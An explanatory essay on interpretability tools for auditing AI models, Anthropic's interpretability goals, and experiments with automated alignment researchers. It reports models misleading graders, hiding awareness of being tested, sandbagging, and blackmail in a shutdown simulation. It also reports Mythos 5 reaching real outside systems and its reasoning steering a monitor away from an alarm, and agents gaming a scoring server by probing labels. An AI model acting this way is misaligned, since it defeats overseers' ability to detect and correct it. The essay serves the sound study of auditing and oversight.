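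The tool has also found reasoning that a model left out of its output. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, then added a line stating that it hadn't used one. The tool's explanations described the line as meant to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers found similar unspoken reasoning about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

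### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. They generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, and had another model check whether any of the explanations referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time.

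The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The team treated this 4% rate as the noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those Opus never mentioned being tested.

A threshold of 5% is not much higher than a noise floor of 4%, and the floor is uncertain because it is based on two cases in 50. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The method is also sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would still count as aware. The larger figures Anthropic reports are more convincing: 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% on ordinary use of Claude's website.

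Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team checked whether the measure changed in conditions that should change that belief. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tried, though some differences were within the noise.

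Šekrst and Geld object that the activations might represent an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark, which would produce the same pattern without any belief about being tested. The steering experiment partly answers this, because the team built its steering vectors from prompts that openly stated that a test was under way. It shows that the tool responds to the idea of testing, but not that Opus's activations represented that idea in the transcripts the team didn't steer.

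The tool also misses cases where a model thinks it is being tested. In a simulation where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model mentioned being tested more often than the explanations did. The team sampled only fifty tokens from responses of several thousand, but even explanations of tokens right next to the model's statement failed to mention a test. The team recommends using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model thinks it is being tested.

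### Finding a hidden motive

Natural language autoencoders did much better than sparse autoencoders when Anthropic reran its auditing game without access to the training data. In a typical winning run, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting it to the other odd behaviours.

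Both tools were trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents about reward models. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, which had been trained on those documents, and it sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. This advantage seems fair, because a developer auditing its own model would have it too.

The choice of layer is harder to defend as realistic, because an auditor who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team used a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The text produced by autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models.

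Natural language autoencoders, unlike sparse autoencoders, also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. A simple search of that data for "reward model" usually found the answer.

### Training models to describe themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known behaviours into hundreds of models, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each of these models describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model built from the same base and ask that model what it does, without reading its activations.

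On AuditBench, agents with the adapter found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the team's comparison and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead over black-box tools may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for text completion with a helper model.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the rebuilt version of Anthropic's reward-model target. With the adapter, the model's responses disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, up from two without it, but never disclosed that the model was trying to score well with reward models. False alarms were also common. With the adapter, two models that sandbagged described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, while comparable models that did not sandbag did so in 15.8% of theirs.

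The method works best for behaviour that a model acquired after the version used to train the adapter. For two AuditBench behaviours, models correctly described the behaviour 22–26% of the time when they had acquired it after that version, but only 8–10% of the time when it was already present in the base model. This seriously limits the method's use for a developer whose model may have had a flaw from the start.

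### One model's account of another

All three methods depend on a language model's account of what a model is doing. With natural language autoencoders, Claude also wrote the descriptions for the initial training and graded many of the results. If the model under study is deceptive, a verbaliser that began as a copy of it might be deceptive too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect less of a problem than this suggests, because training rewards the verbaliser for passing on everything in the activation, so it might report honestly even when the original model would not. In the auditing game, the target had learned to hide its motive and the explanations sometimes exposed it, which gives this view some support. Nobody has shown that the same would happen with a model that developed a hidden aim by itself.

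Using an unrelated model would make the explanation more independent. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a single decoder to explain activations from several models. But the oracle paper by Karvonen and colleagues cites evidence that models explain their own internals better than other models do, so an unrelated model may be less accurate.

Nobody can trace a sentence in an explanation back to the part of the activation that produced it, and the verbaliser, as a full language model, may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by editing an explanation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one example, a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation,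 rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often.

This is good evidence that the activation influenced the choice, because the edit didn't tell the model to prefer odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that it doesn't show the activation was a belief, since editing an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs could have the same effect. The experiment was also fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it with the public version of Opus.

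For everyday use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as leads and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld think this advice works best in cases where auditors have little need for it. Researchers could check the Russian replies against training data, but they would have no such record of a real model's hidden aim. The warning is fair, but a hidden aim that matters should change the model's behavior in some situation, and an explanation that correctly names the aim helps auditors decide which situation to test.

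### More training doesn't always help

In a follow-up published in November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations could reveal things that a model can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. This is stronger evidence than the five original tasks provided, because reading the text was not enough. The benefit may be smaller for more capable models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

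The researchers also gave the verbaliser activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions, and ended training with a short stage in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they had used the same kind of rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

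Longer training sometimes made the verbaliser's explanations less useful to auditors. After the first 100 training steps, they became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is direct evidence for the concern that training on reconstruction loss does not necessarily produce the explanations auditors need.

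Dingeto suggests changing the model under study instead, by training it to keep chosen content readable by a simple probe. An auditor can then compare an explanation with the probe's reading. In a small language model, the probe still detected most lies when Dingeto edited explanations to get a high reconstruction score. But someone has to choose the content in advance, so the method loses the main advantage of a tool that needs no question.

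An autoencoder writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, because the evidence was spread over several tokens, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one token.

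None of these changes helped explain why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen questions with a misleading hint and asked whether its wrong answer came from the hint or would have happened anyway. Performance stopped improving after 100 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which would also explain why the tools failed in Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-editing experiments. Those experiments set a fairly easy standard, because true claims described edits that changed a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false claims described edits that changed it by at most 15.

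## Anthropic's 2027 goal: what would meet it and where it stands

Researchers at Anthropic treat the text from natural language autoencoders as leads to confirm by other means. Meeting the company's best-known public goal for interpretability would take more than leads. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The sentence is part of a passage urging more researchers to join the field, and Amodei did not define its terms.

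### What the words could mean

"By 2027" most naturally means before 1 January 2027, though a looser reading gives Anthropic until the end of 2027. Amodei chose a date around then because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. On that reasoning, the tools have to work on the strongest models of the day, and success on an older, smaller Claude would not count for much.

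Amodei comes closest to listing "model problems" in his description of the "brain scan", his longer-run aspiration, which covers lying, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Elsewhere in the essay he hoped that interpretability would show what dangerous knowledge a model has and limit the range of errors it could make in high-stakes work. A tool could do well on one of these and badly on another, since a tendency to lie may show up in thousands of conversations, while a jailbreak weakness may involve a prompt that nobody has written yet.

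Whether an audit has found "most" problems depends on how one counts them. An audit that found nine irritating habits but not a plan to sabotage research would have caught 90% of the problems and missed nearly all of the danger. The total number of problems in a real model is also unknown, so researchers can calculate a percentage only for problems they planted or ones that came to light later.

It is also unclear what interpretability has to do by itself. Amodei expected developers to use the brain scan together with methods for training and aligning models, and he cited as progress an auditing game in which teams could combine several kinds of evidence. It seems fair to credit interpretability with a detection if it supplied evidence that the other methods lacked, but less fair if someone had already noticed the odd behaviour and used interpretability to explain it, as Anthropic did when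 Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian.

Amodei separately bet that an "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, so he could still be right even if Anthropic misses the 2027 goal. He worried, though, that AI was advancing too quickly to leave that much time.

### What "reliably" would require

A detector's reliability depends on two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real problems it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models it flags by mistake. To know what an alarm means, an auditor also needs the base rate, the share of models that have the problem in the first place. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the base rate, then:

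share of alarms that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a tool has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 2% of models have a certain problem. Of 1,000 models, 20 have the problem, and the tool flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 models without it. Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or about 27%, have the problem. The table shows how much this share depends on the false-alarm rate.

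| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 18 | about 1 | 95% |

A developer that audits a few models a year could accept the first row, because an alarm only prompts a closer look, but it could not when checking individual transcripts. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for a rare kind of incident and found four cases. A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 481,000 false alarms on that collection.

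Before a release, the most important result is usually a clean one, where the tool raises no alarm. In the example, 933 models get a clean result and two of them have the problem, so a clean result cuts the risk from 2% to about 0.2%. But if the problem is well hidden and the tool catches only 10% of such cases, 18 of 949 clean results are wrong, and a clean result cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.9%. An average hit rate would hide this difference, so a test of Anthropic's goal needs a list of problems and a separate hit rate for each kind.

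It also needs many more models than Anthropic has used in its published exercises. In one, a researcher working with an automated agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones. At 95% confidence, those results are consistent with a hit rate as low as 29% and a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. Even finding 18 of 20 faulty models would give a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99% for the hit rate.

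A convincing test would therefore set the list of problems in advance, include dozens of models with each problem, and mix in sound models without telling the auditors which were which. A second group of auditors would do the same work without interpretability tools, so that the tools' contribution could be measured.

### An easier target, and its retirement

In February 2026 Anthropic set a more modest goal with a firmer date. It aimed, by 1 October 2026, to use interpretability in its alignment assessments to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The goal appeared in the company's safety roadmap under the heading "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which refers to the document describing how Claude should behave.

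A single finding that behavioural tests had missed could arguably meet the interpretability part of the goal. Anthropic still had only moderate confidence in that part, compared with high confidence in the rest of the assessment work. Its stated reason was that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

The same goal committed Anthropic to "thoroughly" red-team, or try to break, its alignment arguments. The likely method was to run the whole assessment on models deliberately made misaligned and hard to catch. Anthropic said in February that it had done several limited exercises and would need more to call the work thorough. An edit in July changed only the rule for publishing new versions of the constitution.

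Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. It said interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments and had contributed evidence to every recent system card. It had tested its arguments on misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

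The retirement note does not settle whether Anthropic got its "meaningful signal", because evidence in a system card can merely confirm what the model's behaviour already showed. On a lenient reading, the findings from the 2026 release audits meet the interpretability part of the goal. Anthropic itself said the red-teaming part fell short.

Anthropic handled another goal differently that day. It had promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least equal the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. It built an automated system and tested it on the same eight questions and three generations of safety classifiers that the outsiders had faced. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and Anthropic marked the goal as completed. Alignment is harder to score because nobody knows how many faults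 there are to find, but Anthropic could have set a comparison in advance, such as the number of planted faults that auditors find with and without interpretability.

Anthropic has not replaced the old alignment goal with another dated one. In its October roadmap, it gives target dates for work on security, safeguards and policy, but under alignment it says only that it is reflecting on which goals are most effective. It still expects to be running systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, and it considers it plausible that AI could do this as soon as early 2027.

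### What interpretability has added to release audits

In 2025, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Anthropic has since made this a standard check. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), it tested Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without steering to suppress this awareness in most of the evaluations that its conclusions depended on.

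Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of situations, but did not think it was likely to catch misalignment that appeared only in situations the researchers had not studied. The estimate covers only part of what "most model problems" would include.

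Opus 4.6 behaved in some mildly concerning ways in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business that was not designed to test alignment. The alignment assessment had not found this behavior, and Anthropic would not have expected it from the core alignment results.

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the same steering to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and little change in deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. These results are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. It also did not use steering in its most realistic tests, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

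The tools contributed more when researchers used them to examine specific bad acts. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment that were active during such acts, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either. A person reading only the transcript could have seen the act but not these representations. Of all the audit findings, this one probably best fits the roadmap's term "meaningful signal".

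The same update describes a clear failure of an alignment audit. Anthropic had trained a model to put bugs and flaws into code, but only after people had used it in several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal this behaviour when asked, but the audit missed it because the audit never created the conditions that triggered it. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to produce it.

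All tools that read activations have this limit, because they can show only what is active on the text that researchers give the model. They differ from a medical scan in this respect, since a tumour is present during any scan, but a conditional habit may leave no trace in the activations until its condition arises. Methods that decompose a model's weights could in principle avoid this limit, but they are less developed.

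Anthropic's other exercises had gone better. In one, researchers used realistic variants of the company's training process to make four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The automated behavioural audit rated all four as less aligned than the comparison versions, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each. These results reflect well on Anthropic's audits as a whole, but they are very little evidence about interpretability because they came from observing the models' behaviour.

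In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. By September, it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the increase to the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to a discovery in an audit.

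Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks after it retired the roadmap goal. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a heading, Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the system card's alignment risk update a "delta", meaning that it describes changes rather than making a fresh assessment. Mythos 5.2 is also better able to work without writing out its reasoning, which leaves auditors less written reasoning to examine when they audit its behaviour.

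### A check from real incidents

The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 offer an unplanned test. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic eventually counted four incidents, involving four models.

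Anthropic found all four incidents afterwards, in transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. The fourth dated from January, but staff found it only in August, when they were collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic said in its original report that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the activity either.

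The underlying faults were less surprising. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems they had reached were real, and were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults. In one simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. Behavioural testing had therefore found this kind of problem before the incidents were known, but Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of one this severe.

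Alignment tests had given a faint sign of trouble with Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, and the second was trained without some exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The second version did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

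Once Anthropic knew what to look for, a behavioural test found the problem easily. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before the incidents, nobody had tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted limits. Amodei's brain scan was supposed to help find problems like this that nobody had thought to test for.

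The investigation afterwards was a second opportunity to use interpretability. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the researchers wanted to know whether it believed this. Anthropic had largely accepted such statements in July, but by September it regretted making strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they had written.

The best evidence came from experiments on the model's behaviour. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed a key moment with stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as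 often as before. It reliably stopped only when told outright that the system was live.

The interpretability results supported the same conclusion, but much less firmly. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), natural language autoencoders produced explanations suggesting that the environment was real. Another tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

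The autoencoders also described 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so the autoencoders may only have been describing the text. A comparison on another of the four models, an internal research model, was a little more informative. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack real targets and then continued anyway. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

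Anthropic called this evidence inconclusive on its own and "weakly" suggestive. Of its methods, it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is a little surprising, since the written reasoning had misled the company in July. It also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when it couldn't.

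Evidence that does not come from the model's own account of itself is clearly needed, but it is uncertain whether interpretability can reliably supply it. In the tools' defence, the word "most" in the goal allows for some misses, Anthropic had not tested this kind of situation before release, and working out what a model believes is harder than noticing that it is reckless. But in the investigation the researchers had complete transcripts and knew where the trouble was, and the tools still gave only weak evidence. Anthropic has not reached its 2027 goal and is very unlikely to do so by 1 January, the deadline on a strict reading. A looser reading gives it another year, but someone would first have to measure how many problems the tools find to show that the goal had been met.

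### Nanda's argument

In 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception in advanced AI, though he had once believed it would. Interpretability is attractive for this purpose because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Amodei made the first of these points in his essay. Nanda objects that people who reason this way judge the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those of interpretability.

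He listed many of the latter, including the reconstruction errors that helped turn his team away from full reverse-engineering. Researchers have no correct description of a model to compare their findings with, so they can't easily measure progress. A model may contain some tidy mechanisms and many rare, messy ones. Nanda guessed that deception would be among the tidy ones, but he wasn't sure. A clever enough model might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers can't interpret it with their tools.

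Above all, Nanda doubted that researchers could prove a negative. It was unclear whether they would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it to show that it contains no mechanism for deception. He was more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment where it exists, but he thought researchers would learn little from a search that found nothing. The 10% hit rate in the worked example leads to the same conclusion.

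One reply is that Nanda set a much higher bar than Anthropic did. He was thinking of superintelligence, and suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He did not expect any current approach, including behavioural testing, to achieve that. Amodei's 2027 goal requires finding only "most" problems, so Nanda's argument counts more against the bet on an "MRI for AI" than against the 2027 goal. The lack of correct answers affects both, because Anthropic can't show that it has found most of a model's problems without some idea of how many there are.

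Nanda and Amodei also disagree less than it may seem. Nanda originally set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but acknowledged that Amodei's essay does not explicitly say this. Amodei wrote that the race between interpretability and AI progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and that each advance helps. Nanda likewise wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, which need not be more accurate than the others as long as it fails in different cases.

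Interpretability adds more to behavioural tests when it catches problems they miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of problems and interpretability misses half. If the failures are independent, the two together miss only 10%. If interpretability misses everything that the behavioural tests miss, the two together still miss 20%. Anthropic has seen both patterns. Steering exposed behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 that the ordinary tests had missed. The whole audit failed on the model that needed a shared memory file, because nothing in the audit triggered the behaviour.

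Nanda himself raised automation as another reply. He could not predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research. They might inspect every feature in a dictionary or find a better approach. The labs are counting on something like this. But Nanda thought these systems should probably prioritise other ways of overseeing AI, and he warned that relying on AI labour would introduce errors of its own.

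Chain-of-thought monitoring, which Nanda considered an easier way to make early powerful systems safer, has become a weaker alternative to interpretability since 2025. Models have become better at working without a chain of thought, and Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded a monitor not to raise the alarm. Interpretability is therefore more valuable as a second source of evidence than it was in 2025, even if it is no more dependable.

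Anthropic's own practice supports Nanda's point about proving a negative. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to judge a model definitively by studying it in isolation. It relied partly on the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities, reasoning that a model that still accidentally deleted files and got dates wrong was unlikely to hide a secret goal through a very large number of tests. That argument was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but it weakens as models become more careful, and Anthropic would then have to rely more on interpretability.

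### Who grades the goal

Amodei named no judge for the 2027 goal, so by default Anthropic will decide whether it has succeeded. The company also sets the goals in its roadmap, edits them and reports on the results, though it publishes a record of the changes. All full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can read a version without redactions.

The Trust can also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

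Some outside scrutiny has begun anyway. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It aims to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models. Such a review can establish whether Anthropic has reported a hit rate, but not whether the figure is right.

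METR has deeper access under its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, which runs for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access. Embedded evaluators could hide faulty models among sound ones and count how many of the faulty ones Anthropic's interpretability researchers find.

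## The automated alignment researcher

In OpenAI's 2023 plan, automated interpretability was supposed to help people decide whether to trust an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team before it had built one. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments with such systems. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team, co-wrote the first.

### Nine copies of Claude and a problem from 2023

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude the problem from the OpenAI team's best-known paper: how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. They used the same measure as that paper, performance gap recovered, which runs from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on correct answers).

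The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's methods had done worst. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student about 4 billion, small enough that a training run took under two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each starting from a different, loosely worded research direction. They chose their own ideas, wrote code, trained models, decided what to try next, and shared findings and code with each other. They could not see the correct labels. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the performance gap recovered.

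After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The set-up favoured Claude in some ways. The two researchers had only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well on the test data. One trick was to train with many random seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next. Another was to flip a single prediction and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led the agents to find others.

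As a fairer test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to new data, in maths and coding, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

The researchers also tried one of the better methods, though not the best, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. On Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they had not elicited enough from the model. So far, the experiment is good evidence that Claude can do this kind of research, but it gives little support for the claim that Anthropic can use the findings.

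### Ten failures and a leaderboard

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to train models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, jailbreaks, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each failure, four agents read the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picked a method and described it in a short paper before it had any results. One monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another checked that the code matched the paper. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

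On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. For example, a hypothetical method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 20%. If it makes no progress on the third, it scores zero, so an agent can't score well by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

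Using several benchmarks was essential. When the researchers scored a team on just one benchmark for prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a related benchmark and made the model worse on another, widening the gap by 11.9%.

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. Models trained with the top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, the automated red-teaming tool, to test the chosen methods in open-ended conversations. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

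On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. Methods from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, scoring 2.5 for prompt injection and 5.4 for deception. The agents may therefore have spent much of their time on gains that appear only on the benchmarks, though Chen and colleagues checked just two failures this closely and do not settle the question.

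The training also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers' check on general ability missed these declines because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

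For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each person could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and together they proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures. The team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as Claude's.

Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

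The people, however, wrote down their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, whereas Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Anyone allowed that many attempts would probably improve on a first draft, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

A more even comparison used only agents, which started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The results were similar, which suggests that the agents did not need an experienced researcher's idea to start from. In the April experiment, assigning directions had helped, mainly by stopping the agents from all trying the same thing. In August, teams that started from five different human ideas explored more widely at first than teams that shared one idea, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods and their final results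 were no better.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The 2023 plan was for each generation of models to help align the next. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods.

Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the most striking result of the two experiments, but Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the early version had already had some training on alignment-related data. It is unclear how the two models would compare on problems the audit doesn't cover.

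### Why both tasks had a score

Both teams deliberately chose problems where a computer could grade the answers, which lets an agent try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person to judge each one. Chen and colleagues also consider such work safer to automate, because reviewers could miss an agent's mistakes on problems without clear answers.

OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. The two experiments don't test that assumption, because the researchers picked tasks where it already held. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from running experiments to designing good measures. They hope a general solution to weak supervision would eventually let agents work on problems that have no score.

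Finding unknown problems in a model is much harder to score because nobody knows how many there are. Chen and colleagues say their method is limited for unknown and rare failures, since without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve.

### Nobody looked inside the researcher

OpenAI had planned to use interpretability to check whether such agents were trustworthy, but neither team describes examining its agents' activations for this purpose. In the August experiment, the safeguards were the two monitors, the held-out data and a scan of the agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought.

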